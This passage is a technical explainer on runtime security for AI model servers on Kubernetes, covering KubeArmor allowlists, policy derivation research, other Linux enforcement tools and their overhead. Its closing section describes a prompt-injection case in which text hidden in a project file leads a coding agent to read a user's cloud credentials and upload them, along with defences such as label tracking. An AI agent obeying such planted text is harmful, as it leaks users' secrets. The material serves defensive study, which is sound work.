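kubectl exec -n inference test-server -- python3.12 -c \
  "import shutil, subprocess; shutil.copy('/usr/bin/true', '/tmp/probe'); subprocess.run(['/tmp/probe'])"
```

A failed command shows that the rule works only if nothing else could have caused the failure. The second command needs a dummy secret in the test pod, because without one Python would fail simply because the file doesn't exist. An attempt to write to `/usr/` would also fail, but probably because the `vllm` user lacks ordinary permission to write there, rather than because of KubeArmor's rule. Running the same command with the file posture set to `audit` helps to separate the causes. If the command still fails, something other than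 the allowlist is blocking it.

In AccuKnox's demonstration, `curl` failed with "Could not resolve host", which means it never found the site's address. Connecting directly to a numeric address is a better test of the network policy, provided the operator first confirms that an unrestricted pod can reach that address. The metadata address `169.254.169.254` is worth testing separately because some network plugins treat traffic to the node differently.

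The alert should also match the attempt. In AccuKnox's `ping` test on DVWA, KubeArmor blocks the program from starting. But the expected alert in *Process Whitelisting* comes from a pod running the web server nginx, and it records that `ping` started and that KubeArmor then denied it a network socket. Both results include the words "Permission denied", so an operator who looked only for those words would miss the difference. The alert also gives the policy's name as `DefaultPosture`, because KubeArmor blocked an unlisted operation and no specific Block rule matched.

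The operator also has to check that the server still works by starting it from the prepared cache and sending it requests of different lengths. An unusual request may need GPU code that isn't in the cache. The operator has to repeat both sets of tests whenever the image changes. For example, upgrading from Python 3.12 to 3.13 would change the interpreter's path, and the policy would then block the server from starting.

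## How is a policy derived without breaking the workload?

The allowlist for the example server came from documentation and forum threads, and it probably still omits something. Writing a policy by hand also requires someone who knows the program well. AccuKnox argues in *Auto Discovery of K8s Security Policies* that security teams often lack this knowledge and so struggle to remove permissions that developers granted. Researchers and vendors have therefore built tools that derive policies by recording what a program does, analysing its code, or having a language model write a draft.

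### Observing too little or too much

Redis, an in-memory database, also saves its data to disk with system calls such as `fsync`. *BEACON* (Kang, Marin and colleagues, 2025) found that Redis made these calls only when clients sent it work. If an operator records an idle Redis container and permits only the system calls it made, the database will start normally, then fail with "Operation not permitted" when it first tries to save data.

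A longer and more varied recording makes such failures less likely. But it also adds permissions that the program rarely uses and an intruder can use at any time. In the worst case, the recording includes an attack, because a recorder cannot distinguish an intruder's shell from one the program needs.

Kang and colleagues assume that a container image is clean when they record it, because cloud providers usually scan images first. That assumption isn't always safe, since the malicious versions of Ultralytics came through the project's own release process. Recording in a test cluster that outsiders can't reach keeps intruders' activity out of the recording, but it doesn't help if the image already contains an attacker's code.

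### Recording what the program does

KubeArmor published an example in 2022 that shows how a recording becomes a policy. The workload is WordPress, a program for running websites.

1. KubeArmor logs the program launches, file accesses and network connections in the container, along with the program responsible for each.
2. A separate program, the discovery engine, collects these events over a period and counts repeats. WordPress made one outgoing connection, from PHP to its database on port 3306.
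3. The engine generalises. PHP accessed files in `/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/` 31 times, which the summary reduces to one line for the whole directory. A rule for the directory will survive a library update, but it also permits files that PHP never opened.
4. The engine writes Allow rules for what remains, which should apply only to the container it recorded.

Every event in the example last occurred within the same ten seconds, apparently while the container was starting. During that time, the shell `bash` launched six utilities, including `sed` and `mkdir`. A policy learned from this recording would permit the shell and these utilities for as long as the container ran, even if only the start-up script needed them. It would also omit anything WordPress does only later, perhaps when someone uploads a picture.

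Separate policies for starting and running would solve part of this. SPEAKER, an older research tool that Kang and colleagues describe, enforces one policy for roughly the first two minutes and then removes the system calls that the container no longer needs. *Timeloops* (2022) instead learns while the container serves real users. It starts with an empty list and decides whether to add each new system call when the container first makes it.

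BEACON addresses the omissions by running each container repeatedly under different conditions. It varies Docker options, such as memory limits and network settings, and sends the container eight kinds of workload with different mixes of reads, writes and deletions. eBPF programs record the system calls and capabilities the container uses in each run. Testing every combination would take too long, so BEACON assumes that a container under two conditions needs whatever it needed under each one separately. Kang and colleagues tested this assumption in 384 cases. The prediction was exact in 62.5% and differed by one system call in the rest.

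With the Docker options applied, 85 of 167 images used at least 5% more system calls than without them. With the workloads running, 28 of 71 images used at least 5% more than without them. The paper's more prominent figures, increases of 11% and 22%, come from 15 images that the researchers selected from each group.

BEACON also lets the operator decide how to treat operations that occurred only under some conditions. It gives each possible policy two scores:

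```text
security      = 1 - (severity of the worst known flaw linked
                     to any permitted operation) / 10
functionality = (tested conditions under which the container
                 needs nothing outside the policy)
                / (all tested conditions)
```

Severity runs from 0 to 10. A policy with a functionality score of 0.25 gives the container everything it needs in only a quarter of the tested conditions. The security score is crude because it depends entirely on the most dangerous operation the policy permits. Removing nine dangerous system calls doesn't improve the score if an equally dangerous tenth remains.

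BEACON generates seccomp filters and capability lists, which mainly protect the kernel. It doesn't generate file rules, so it couldn't have produced the KubeArmor policy for the example server.

### Analysing the code

A tool can instead examine the program's code, list the functions it could reach and work out which system calls they make. The resulting policy doesn't depend on what users happened to do during a recording, but it tends to be too loose because the analysis includes code that the program never runs in practice. Kang and colleagues compared BEACON with Confine, which uses this kind of analysis, on 54 images. BEACON permitted at least 100 fewer system calls for about 80% of them.

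They also checked how often each tool's policies withheld a system call or capability needed to exploit one of 45 known kernel flaws. BEACON's policies did in roughly 85% of cases and Confine's in roughly 60%. These percentages count withheld permissions rather than failed attacks, but the researchers also showed that BEACON's policies stopped two real exploits. One of these, for Dirty COW, relies on the system call `madvise`, which BEACON could remove from only 22 of 71 images because the others used it.

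*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, notes that code analysis remains weak for interpreted languages and for libraries that a program loads while running. vLLM depends heavily on both. Analysing only the Python interpreter would reveal a program that can make almost any system call. The files vLLM opens also depend on the model and the operator's settings.

*KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies code analysis to the narrower question of which Linux capabilities a container needs. Liu and colleagues first surveyed 150 open-source projects that define Kubernetes containers. Of these, 112 (74.67%) set no capability configuration and so accepted whatever the container runtime granted. Only 19.33% dropped all capabilities, as Kubernetes' Restricted standard requires. Companies may use stricter settings in their own clusters, which the survey did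 not cover.

KubeCap derives a configuration in five steps:

1. It fills in the project's templates to get the pod descriptions that Kubernetes would receive.
2. It finds the program that each container actually starts, looking past any wrapper scripts, and locates its source code.
3. It follows the code from the program's main function and lists the system calls that the program can reach.
4. It matches these calls against rules about the Linux kernel. Some depend on a call's arguments. For example, `fcntl` does many jobs, and a program needs the capability `CAP_LEASE` only if it uses `fcntl` to set a lease on a file.
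5. It writes a new pod description that drops all capabilities and adds back the ones the program seems to need.

KubeCap removed an average of 54.97% of the capabilities across ten Go projects. Podinfo, a small web application, went from fourteen capabilities to four. The average gives every capability equal weight, although some are far more dangerous than others.

Liu and colleagues tested whether three of the ten projects still worked, and all three did. One of them, Amazon's networking plugin for Kubernetes, kept running without the capability to craft raw packets but failed without the network administration capability. Its container also had to stay in privileged mode, which normally grants every capability, so removing the raw packet capability from the list may have achieved little.

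The example model server's pod description already drops all capabilities, so the server doesn't need this analysis for them. Working out which files and programs it needs is harder, and KubeCap doesn't do that.

### Drafting with a language model

To derive KubeCap's kernel rules, Liu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini extracts of kernel code and asked which system calls and arguments require which capabilities. They checked 97 of its conditional rules by hand and found 77 correct. An error rate of about one in five is too high for unsupervised use, but people have to check these rules only once for each kernel version, not for every container.

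*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft the policy. It collects logs of requests to the Kubernetes API, network connections and activity inside containers, then reduces each log to a list of the distinct values in each field. This shortens the model's input by up to 99.96% but discards how often each value occurred. A connection that an intruder made once may therefore look as normal as one the program makes every minute.

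The model works through a series of prompts. To write a network policy, it analyses the pod's configuration, looks for communication patterns in the logs, and drafts rules that permit those patterns. KubeGuard can also compare an existing policy with the logs and suggest permissions to remove. A person decides whether to apply its recommendations.

Sgan Cohen and colleagues tested KubeGuard on two demonstration web shops. The logs supported 94.5% of the rules in the network policies that GPT-4o drafted, and the drafts included 92.6% of the rules they should have had. The missing rules matter most for reliability, because each could block a legitimate connection. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, scored about 81% and 80% on the same measures. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better.

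GPT-4o made no errors on Roles, which list what an identity may do through the Kubernetes API. audit2rbac, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, also included every necessary permission, but only 21% of the permissions it granted were necessary.

The researchers derived the answer key from the application's logs too. A perfect score therefore means that the model followed the logs, and both the draft and the answer key could be missing a permission that the shop needs once a month. KubeGuard handles Roles, network policies and Deployments (the descriptions from which Kubernetes creates pods), but it doesn't write KubeArmor policies.

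A model that is repeatedly asked to tighten a policy can remove too much. Llama's network policies improved over three rounds, but in the fourth the model removed some legitimate rules, and its scores dropped before recovering in the fifth. An operator therefore can't assume that the latest draft is the best.

### Why model servers are harder to profile

A model server's behaviour can depend on its previous run. An operator who records vLLM with an empty cache will permanently permit compilers and a shell, while one who records it with a full cache may leave out programs it needs later. The preparation pod in the worked example is one way to avoid this choice.

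Changing the model can also change what the server needs, because a new architecture may use different GPU routines, additional Python packages or a compiler that the previous model didn't use. Driver updates affect the container even if its image stays the same, because the container runtime usually mounts NVIDIA's driver libraries from the node. Their file names include the driver's version number, so a rule for the exact file would stop matching after an update, but a rule for its directory would still work.

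The server may also need files, programs and connections at start-up that it doesn't need afterwards, but a single policy has to permit them at all times. An operator could apply a stricter KubeArmor policy once the server is ready, but would have to remove it before each restart, including restarts that Kubernetes begins without warning.

No published study appears to have derived and tested a policy for a model-serving container. BEACON used workloads for databases and web servers and excluded general-purpose language images such as Python's.

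The closest work suggests that models themselves are quite predictable. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, recorded the system calls that models caused and grouped them into security-relevant actions, such as creating a process. They then defined which actions to expect while a framework loads, runs or trains a model. Their tool raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face. They attribute this to different models mostly using the same framework in slightly different ways.

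However, their study looked at models running on a user's own machine, without a server's network traffic, worker processes and caches. It gives some hope that one policy could cover many models if the operator controls the software around them. Until someone tests this, an operator should record the server's behavior with empty and full caches, with each model and GPU type it will use, and with requests of very different lengths.

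### From audit mode to blocking

In KubeArmor's command-line tool, `karmor summary` shows what a workload has done, including which programs have read the service-account token. `karmor recommend` suggests policies from a library of templates, using the container image, the pod description or the running cluster to fill in details such as labels. The templates block behaviour that is suspicious in most containers, so they work without a long recording but contain little that is specific to the program.

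AccuKnox's tool, `knoxctl`, has a `discover` command for policies based on a workload's recorded behaviour. According to AccuKnox's *Discovery Engine*, it can produce Kubernetes network policies as well as KubeArmor ones. The open-source version of the engine may no longer be actively developed. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked its repository in November 2024, the last change was from October 2023.

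AccuKnox's *CWPP Playbook* describes the usual route from a suggested policy to an enforced one:

1. The operator applies the discovered policy in audit mode.
2. If the server does something legitimate that the policy doesn't list, the operator updates the policy.
3. Once no more deviations appear, AccuKnox marks the policy as stable.
4. The operator changes the namespace's default posture to `block`.
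5. When the application changes, the operator returns the namespace to `audit` so that the engine can learn the new behaviour.

AccuKnox's *App Hardening* recommends two to three weeks in audit mode for its template policies. Sgan Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that most ordinary behaviour appears much sooner. In their week-long test, the logs of network and container activity stopped changing much after about four hours, and the Kubernetes logs after about 1.75 days. But a program generated the test traffic, and the researchers warn that useful logs require representative traffic. A policy can also look stable because nobody used some feature, and even three weeks may not include a monthly job or a rare error.

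The last step of AccuKnox's procedure is risky. The posture applies to the whole namespace, so returning one server to `audit` stops KubeArmor from enforcing the allowlists of every other workload there. An update could also bring in a poisoned package, and the engine would record its behaviour as normal. It's safer to leave the production namespace in `block`, record the new version in a separate test namespace, and compare its policy with the current one before deploying. If the new version of a model server needs a shell or an outside address that the old one didn't, someone should find out why. Explicit Block rules, such as the one for the service-account token, can stay on during the recording.

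A policy that blocks legitimate operations can take a server out of service. If it blocks a file that vLLM needs at start-up, the server may exit and fail again each time Kubernetes restarts it, possibly after reloading the weights. An operator with several copies of a server can limit the damage by enforcing a new policy on one copy first, in its own namespace, while the others continue under the old policy.

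Policies also tend to become looser over time, because operators notice missing permissions but not unnecessary ones. KubeGuard compares existing permissions with recent logs to find the unnecessary ones. The operator still has to decide whether an unused permission is obsolete or needed for a rare event.

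## How do other enforcement tools differ from KubeArmor, and what does enforcement cost?

KubeArmor blocks operations at LSM hooks, after the kernel has identified the file or program involved. Other Linux tools make their checks at different points, which largely determines what they can check and whether they can block an operation or only report it. Operators can run most of these tools alongside KubeArmor on the same node.

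### Removing system calls with seccomp

seccomp checks a system call as it enters the kernel, before the kernel acts on it. The container runtime attaches a filter, which is a small program, when it starts the container, and every process in the container inherits that filter. The filter receives the number of the system call and its arguments as raw numbers. It can let the call through, return an error or kill the process.

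An operator can use a seccomp filter to block whole system calls for every process in a container. A model server has no reason to load a kernel module or mount a file system, so the filter can refuse those calls, whereas KubeArmor's system-call rules can only log them. The filter also checks each call before the kernel executes it, which keeps an attacker away from the kernel code behind the blocked calls. KubeArmor's eBPF program runs later, at an LSM hook, when the kernel has already executed part of the system call, and that part may contain a flaw.

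seccomp can't judge a file path, however. When a process calls `openat`, the filter sees only the address in the process's memory where the path is written, and it cannot follow that address. Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF-PATROL*, which presents a research tool for containers, point out that seccomp therefore can't tell the opening of `/etc/shadow` from the opening of `/tmp/file`. They go too far when they write that seccomp ignores arguments altogether, because a filter can compare plain numbers, such as the kind of socket a process requests. Letting filters follow pointers wouldn't solve the problem either, because, as Isovalent's *File Monitoring with eBPF and Tetragon (Part 1)* points out, path checks at the system call have a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

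seccomp and KubeArmor make up for each other's gaps. vLLM has to open its weight files, so its seccomp filter must permit `openat`, and the filter then permits it for the service-account token too. KubeArmor can allow the weights and refuse the token.

The opposite case is Dirty Pipe, a 2022 kernel flaw that let an unprivileged process overwrite files it was only allowed to read. The exploit used the system call `splice`, which default container profiles allow. A KubeArmor `readOnly` rule probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the process opened the file just for reading. A seccomp filter that blocked `splice` would have, but it might also break programs that use the call legitimately.

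### AppArmor, SELinux and Landlock

AppArmor, like KubeArmor, bases its decisions on file paths. An AppArmor profile lists the files that a program may read, write or execute, and the kernel applies the list to every process running under that profile. An operator can use AppArmor without KubeArmor by writing a profile, loading it on every node where the pod might run and naming it in the pod description. According to KubeArmor, editing a default profile may open new security holes because the effects of a change are hard to predict. This warning is also an argument for using KubeArmor, which writes the profiles itself.

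SELinux decides access based on labels. Each process has a label called a domain, and each file or other object has one called a type, as Brimhall, Garrard and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Linux Mandatory Access Control Policy Enforcement Mechanisms*. For example, a rule might allow processes in the Apache web server's domain to read files of the Apache log type. SELinux caches recent decisions and computes a new one from the full policy when the cache has no answer.

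SELinux labels the file itself, so reaching the file through a symbolic link with a different name doesn't change its decision. On nodes that use SELinux, container runtimes usually run all ordinary containers in one domain and add category numbers to keep them apart. This stops a model server from reading the node's files or another container's files. But every file in an image normally has the same type, so the standard policy doesn't distinguish the Python interpreter from a shell in the same image. A custom policy could distinguish them, if the operator is able to write one. Brimhall and colleagues cite a 2011 usability study that found SELinux seriously hard to use and AppArmor substantially easier.

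Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. The program specifies which directories it will still need and, on newer kernels, which TCP ports. It cannot lift these restrictions later, and any program it starts inherits them. Engineering Everything with eBPF's *Linux Security Module (LSM)* shows a kernel that runs Landlock, AppArmor and BPF-LSM together.

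KubeArmor policies for model servers have to permit start-up operations for as long as the container runs. With Landlock, a server could instead open its weights and then give up access to the files it no longer needs, but its developers would have to add this to their code. They would also have to apply a first set of restrictions before loading the model, because code hidden in a pickle file runs during loading.

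### Refusing an operation or killing the process

KubeArmor's documentation contrasts inline enforcement with tools that kill a process or pod after detecting suspicious activity. These tools let the attacker's program start, and before they react, it may delete, encrypt or send out files, or interfere with the logs that would have revealed it.

Some tools react much faster by sending the kill signal from an eBPF program inside the kernel during the forbidden operation. Tetragon, a security tool from the developers of the networking project Cilium, can do this. But Tetragon's *Enforcement* warns that the signal doesn't always stop the operation that triggered it. If Tetragon kills a process during a `write` call, the data may still reach the file.

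Haesbaert's *Signaling from within*, an article for the security company Elastic, explains the delay. A process in the middle of a system call may hold locks and other kernel resources, and if it ended at that moment, nothing would release them. The kernel therefore records the signal and normally acts on it when the process is about to return from the kernel to its own code. By then the system call has usually taken effect.

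Haesbaert tested this with an eBPF program that killed any process trying to open a file with a particular name. When the program `touch` tried to create that file, the kernel killed `touch`, but an empty file appeared anyway. He then sent kill signals during other operations:

- Deleting, renaming and truncating files took effect on every file system he tested, as did changing their permissions.
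- Writes to a file depended on the file system. tmpfs, ext4 and XFS check for a waiting kill signal before they write, so they stopped. Btrfs doesn't check, and the write went through.
- The system call `fork`, which creates a new process, did not take effect.

Haesbaert ran these tests on Linux 6.1 and 6.5, and the details could change in other versions. The results mean that the operator of a model server can't rely on a kill signal to protect the weights from deletion. He calls LSM hooks the preferred method. Elastic was investigating kill signals for older kernels and for processors on which eBPF programs couldn't use those hooks.

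Unlike refusing an operation, killing the process stops the attacker's code. But if that code runs inside the model server's process, the kill also ends every user's request and clears the weights from GPU memory. Kubernetes then restarts the server, and if the malicious model file is still on the volume, the attacker's code runs again. A mistake in the policy also does more harm, because a kill takes down the whole server, while a refused file access might cause only one request to fail.

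Tetragon policies can kill a process or override a function's return value. With an override, the kernel skips the function and returns an error to its caller. According to Tetragon's documentation, this generally works only for system calls and security check functions. Tetragon can apply an override from a kprobe if the kernel was built with that feature enabled, which is an exception to Galletta's classification of kprobes as observation-only. The documentation recommends combining the kill signal with an override when the operation must not complete.

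Tetragon can also use LSM hooks. Engineering Everything with eBPF lists them as attachment points for Tetragon policies, along with kprobes, tracepoints and uprobes (points in ordinary programs). KubeArmor's criticism therefore applies to a Tetragon policy that only sends a kill signal, but not to one that returns an error from a security check.

In KubeArmor, the operator writes Block and the tool chooses the hook, whereas in Tetragon the operator usually names the kernel function, the arguments to examine and the action. According to a comparison by owLSM, a rival project, Tetragon 1.6.1 can attach to more parts of the kernel than owLSM can, but its policies require knowledge of the kernel and cannot match regular expressions. owLSM published the comparison to show that its own enforcement is better, so its choice of features may not be neutral.

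Some Tetragon policies only log events. Galletta examined an example policy from the project that monitors kernel module loading and found that it logs each attempt but doesn't block it, so copying it would not stop an attack.

### Falco and Nirmata Runtime

Falco mainly raises alerts. It collects events through tracepoints, and a program outside the kernel compares them with Falco's rules. One default rule raises an alert when a program that isn't on a list of trusted readers opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key or a Kubernetes secret. By the time the alert arrives, the program may have already read the file. A companion program, Falco Talon, can respond, for example by deleting the pod, but also only after the event.

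Galletta rewrote this rule for BPFence, keeping the same list of files but using an LSM hook instead of a tracepoint. The new rule could refuse the access. The limitation therefore came from where Falco observes the event, not from the condition in the rule.

Falco is still useful for behaviour that an operator can't forbid outright. If engineers sometimes need a shell in a test server, a KubeArmor rule against shells would block their work, but a Falco alert would record the shell without stopping it. A wrong Falco rule causes false alarms instead of an outage.

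Nirmata Runtime, announced in August 2026, is the newest of these tools. It comes from the company that created Kyverno, a widely used tool that checks pod descriptions before Kubernetes accepts them. Bugwadia's *Introducing Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno* explains that, like KubeArmor, it attaches BPF-LSM programs to program launches and file openings. It also attaches other eBPF programs to a pod's outgoing traffic. Policies start in monitor mode, which records what they would have blocked.

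Nirmata Runtime's traffic rules go further than those in KubeArmor's 2024 policy language. An operator can list permitted destinations by name and permitted application protocols. If a pod may use only TLS, the encryption used for secure web connections, the tool should block an unencrypted reverse shell even on port 443, the usual port for such connections. It reports domain name lookups but doesn't block them, because Bugwadia considers the failures that blocking could cause worse than the traffic it would stop.

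One of Bugwadia's example policies may not protect the file it names. It denies access to `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`, but that path is a symbolic link, and Nirmata Runtime, like KubeArmor, checks the resolved path. Unless the tool also resolves the path in the rule, a process could still read the token. An operator can check this with a dummy token in a test pod. Nirmata still labels the policy format `v1alpha1`, so it may change. Bugwadia's announcement contains no performance figures.

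### What a check costs

The kernel developers who argued over indirect calls in February 2020 had few measurements. Edge reports that Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF developer, suggested taking eBPF enforcement out of the LSM framework, which would force anyone building a kernel to choose between it and modules such as AppArmor. Casey Schaufler replied that LSM had always added overhead and that people who couldn't accept it should leave or help to reduce it, while Kees Cook asked for measurements.

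When developers proposed faster direct calls in August 2020, Morris (2020), in *[RFC] security*, questioned whether the gain would matter once a hook did real work. Singh (2024), in *Reduce overhead of LSMs with static calls*, measured the change with BPF-LSM and SELinux active under their default policies. Passing data through pipes became 9.5% faster, writing files 6.6% and creating processes 2.3%, and the overall score rose by 3.5%. Kernels older than Linux 6.12, which introduced the change, are therefore noticeably slower at some operations, even with no eBPF program attached.

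Brimhall and colleagues compared BPF-LSM with SELinux in 2023 on an Amazon cloud machine with one virtual processor and 1 gigabyte of memory. They tested three operations: connecting to a network address, running a program with another user's privileges and tracing a process. They tested each operation once with a policy that allowed it and once with a policy that refused it, and ran all six tests both with no pause between attempts and with ten-second pauses.

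With no pause, BPF-LSM was faster in all six tests. With pauses, SELinux was faster in three, BPF-LSM was faster in two, and neither was faster in the other. The differences ranged from 12 to 92 microseconds.

This result is dated and has little bearing on model servers. The tests ran before Linux 6.12 and didn't measure opening ordinary files, which a Python server does constantly as it starts. The policies also differed. In the network test, the SELinux policy kept a class of users from using sockets, while the eBPF program looked up the destination in a list of forbidden addresses.

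Galletta's 2026 measurements are more useful because they break down the overhead. On a laptop running Linux 6.8, opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) without any check. A BPFence policy with one rule added 240 nanoseconds, or 18%, and a policy with twenty rules added 295. About 70% of the one-rule policy's overhead came from finding the file's full path, which supports Morris's suspicion that the work inside the hook matters most. For a process that the policy didn't cover, the check added only 61 nanoseconds.

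The smallest difference that Brimhall and colleagues reported, 12 microseconds, is about fifty times as long as Galletta's whole one-rule check. Their figures may therefore include much more than the time each module took to decide.

Galletta tested BPFence on a real program, the web server nginx, with a policy that combined two sets of rules. Throughput fell 5.5%, from 155,798 to 147,223 requests per second. Each request was for a 1-kilobyte file, so nginx had little other work to do and the checks took up a relatively large share of its time. KubeArmor could slow programs more or less than BPFence does, since it searches for rules differently and Galletta didn't test it.

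Reported overheads for other tools vary. Ghimire and colleagues found that their research tool slowed Redis by 2.1% and nginx by 2.5%, but they write that it evaluates policies asynchronously, so the kernel doesn't wait for a decision. A tool that blocks operations before they take effect can't save time that way. Galletta cites an independent 2025 study that measured overheads of 9.79% for Tetragon and 9.96% for Falco in a small synthetic test, and notes that both vendors report lower figures. Falco doesn't block operations, so the similar results suggest that collecting and reporting events may add more overhead than blocking does.

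*eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and found a median overhead of 2.4% of processor use, with overhead of 10–20% for code the kernel runs very often. It covers network filters and intrusion detectors too, so the median is only a rough guide for a tool like KubeArmor. It also found that researchers had seldom tested these systems in production.

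### What this means for GPU inference

Brimhall, Ghimire, Galletta and their colleagues measured CPU workloads, not GPU inference, so the effect on a server such as vLLM can only be estimated from how the server works.

Start-up involves the most checks. Suppose the server opens 10,000 files, and each check takes the 240 nanoseconds that Galletta measured for one rule. The checks would add 2.4 milliseconds to a start-up that may take minutes. Even if KubeArmor's checks took ten times as long, nobody would notice the delay.

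Once the server is running, most of its GPU work doesn't go through an LSM hook, although some of the system calls for handling requests do. A thousand checks at 240 nanoseconds each would add about a quarter of a millisecond to a reply that often takes several seconds.

Enforcement could slow other AI workloads more. A job that prepares training data from millions of small files spends much of its time opening them, and a compiler may launch hundreds of short-lived programs. Logging many events could also slow a workload, because the kernel has to pass each recorded event to the security tool's daemon, which competes with the model server for processor time. If the processor falls behind in preparing the next batch of requests, the GPU has to wait.

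An operator can measure how much KubeArmor slows a particular server by sending it the same requests with and without KubeArmor on the node, and comparing start-up time, delay before the first token and tokens per second. Audit mode is a poor baseline because KubeArmor's eBPF programs make the same checks in audit mode as when blocking.

### Choosing a combination

The container runtime's default seccomp profile and the KubeArmor allowlist are a reasonable starting point for the example vLLM server. Falco or Tetragon can add alerts for suspicious behaviour that the allowlist permits. On a node without BPF-LSM, AppArmor can enforce most of the same file and program rules.

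| Tool | Where it checks | What it can judge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Entry to a system call | The call and its plain numeric arguments | Refuses, kills or logs |
| AppArmor | LSM hooks | Paths, capabilities and some network operations | Refuses or logs |
| SELinux | LSM hooks | Labels on processes and objects | Refuses or logs |
| Landlock | LSM hooks | Files and, on newer kernels, TCP ports | Refuses |
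| KubeArmor | LSM hooks, through BPF-LSM or AppArmor | Paths, calling programs, protocols and capabilities | Refuses or logs; only logs system calls |
| Falco | Mainly system-call tracepoints | Details of the call, process and container | Reports |
| Tetragon | Kernel functions, tracepoints or LSM hooks that the operator chooses | Arguments available at that point | Reports, kills or refuses |
| Nirmata Runtime | LSM hooks, and eBPF programs on outgoing traffic | Paths, destinations and application protocols | Reports or refuses; only reports domain lookups |

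## Can kernel policies restrain an AI agent that has been manipulated?

A short allowlist can protect the example vLLM server because the server never starts a shell, edits a project or chooses its own internet destinations. A coding agent may do all three within a minute. If text hidden in a file or web page manipulates the agent's model, the agent uses the same shell and the same kinds of connection as before, but for the attacker's purpose.

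*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test in the directory `~/proj`. The agent reads the test, edits the code and runs `pip`, which downloads a package. But one of the files contains an instruction to upload the user's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside host. The agent obeys by running `cat` to read the credentials and passing the output to `curl`, which connects to the attacker's machine.

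The operator could forbid the agent to read credentials, but then the agent couldn't deploy the finished program when the user asked. The operator could also forbid unknown destinations, but then the agent couldn't look up documentation. If the operator permits both, a KubeArmor policy won't block either step. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed network list is therefore either insecure or too restrictive. For instance, fetching a web address is usually harmless unless the address itself contains confidential data.

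To distinguish the attack from ordinary work, a policy has to check more than the current operation. It can also check what happened earlier, what the user asked for, or both.

### Following the data

BPFence, the research system that tracks earlier events, has a policy for this kind of theft. It blocks a network connection if the same process has already read a sensitive file. Galletta tested the policy on a program that attempted both steps and on a harmless program, and it stopped only the first program.

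In the example, however, `cat` reads the credentials and `curl` makes the connection, so a separate memory for each process would not link the two. BPFence can also keep one memory for a whole container. That would block the upload, but once any process had read the credentials, no process in the container could open a new connection.

Information-flow tracking is more precise. It labels processes, files and other objects to record what data may have reached them. A process that reads a labelled file acquires the file's label and passes that label to anything it writes. The table compares this with a fixed list that permits each step.

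| Step | Fixed list | Label tracking |
|---|---|---|
| `pip` connects to a package site | Permits | Permits, because `pip` has no label |
| `cat` reads the credentials | Permits | Permits, and labels `cat` "secret" |
| `cat` passes its output to `curl` | Permits | Permits, and labels `curl` "secret" |
| `curl` connects to an outside host | Permits | Refuses |

FLOWSH, a shell for AI agents that Kim and colleagues built, gives each command a label that combines those of everything it might depend on:

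```text
label(command) = label(agent's context)
                 joined with the labels of all files it opened
                 joined with the labels of all hosts it contacted
```

The label lists who may read the data and records whether the data is trusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a result that draws on both. One untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. In an example policy from Kim and colleagues, FLOWSH blocks a request only if untrusted content may have influenced the command and the recipient isn't entitled to the data. An agent that had read only trusted text could therefore still send the credentials where the user wanted them.

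Labels spread further than the data does because FLOWSH can't detect what a command does with a file's contents, so it counts any file opened for reading as read. In a long session, more and more of what the agent touches gets labeled secret or untrusted, until ordinary work needs an exception.

### Rules that depend on the project

ActPlane, from June 2026, tracks labels inside the kernel. Its eBPF programs store each object's labels as 64 bits in a map, so combining two sets of labels takes a single operation. At each relevant event, the programs update the labels and check the rules. A rule can block an operation through BPF-LSM, kill the process afterwards, or only send the agent a message.

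Rules can also depend on the order of events. For example, ActPlane can stop an agent from committing code unless the tests have succeeded since the last edit.

To find out how often projects need such rules, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined 64 popular code repositories that contain written instructions for AI agents. They found 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set conditions on something an agent does:

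| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain changes before making them |
| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one programming construct to another |
| A single operation | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| The history of earlier operations | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

A kernel tool that checks each operation on its own could therefore enforce at most 29% of these policies, and ActPlane could enforce up to 45%. The 16% that depend on earlier operations include a rule against sending data from a file of secrets over the network, so they matter more for security than their share suggests. Such policies appeared in 81% of the repositories.

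Most policies also left out details that a rule needs. Of those that a system could check, 73.6% relied on knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command runs "the test suite". Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the detailed rules, since it has already read the project. Its rules can add to those loaded before it started but can't weaken them. An attacker who controls the agent could make it write useless rules for itself, so Zheng and colleagues treat only the earlier rules as a security guarantee.

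They tested such fixed rules on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which completing the task involves doing something unsafe. Before each task, a language model read its description and wrote a policy. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

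The 28 misses were of three kinds. In some, the harm was in a chat message, which involved no forbidden operation. In others, it was in the contents of a file that the agent was allowed to write. In the rest, the agent changed data inside a separate service, such as a database in another container, where ActPlane's hooks didn't observe the change.

This trial is weaker evidence about prompt injection because the model that wrote the policies could often find the dangerous file or command in the task description. In an injection attack, the user's request is harmless, and the attacker's aim appears only later, in something the agent reads.

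ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's recorded actions by 1.9%, because the agent spent much of its time waiting for its model. It slowed a Linux kernel build, which constantly launches programs and opens files, by up to 8.4%.

### Limits taken from the user's request

Argus, from November 2026, uses the request itself to decide what an agent may do. It needs no changes to the agent or its model, and works in five steps:

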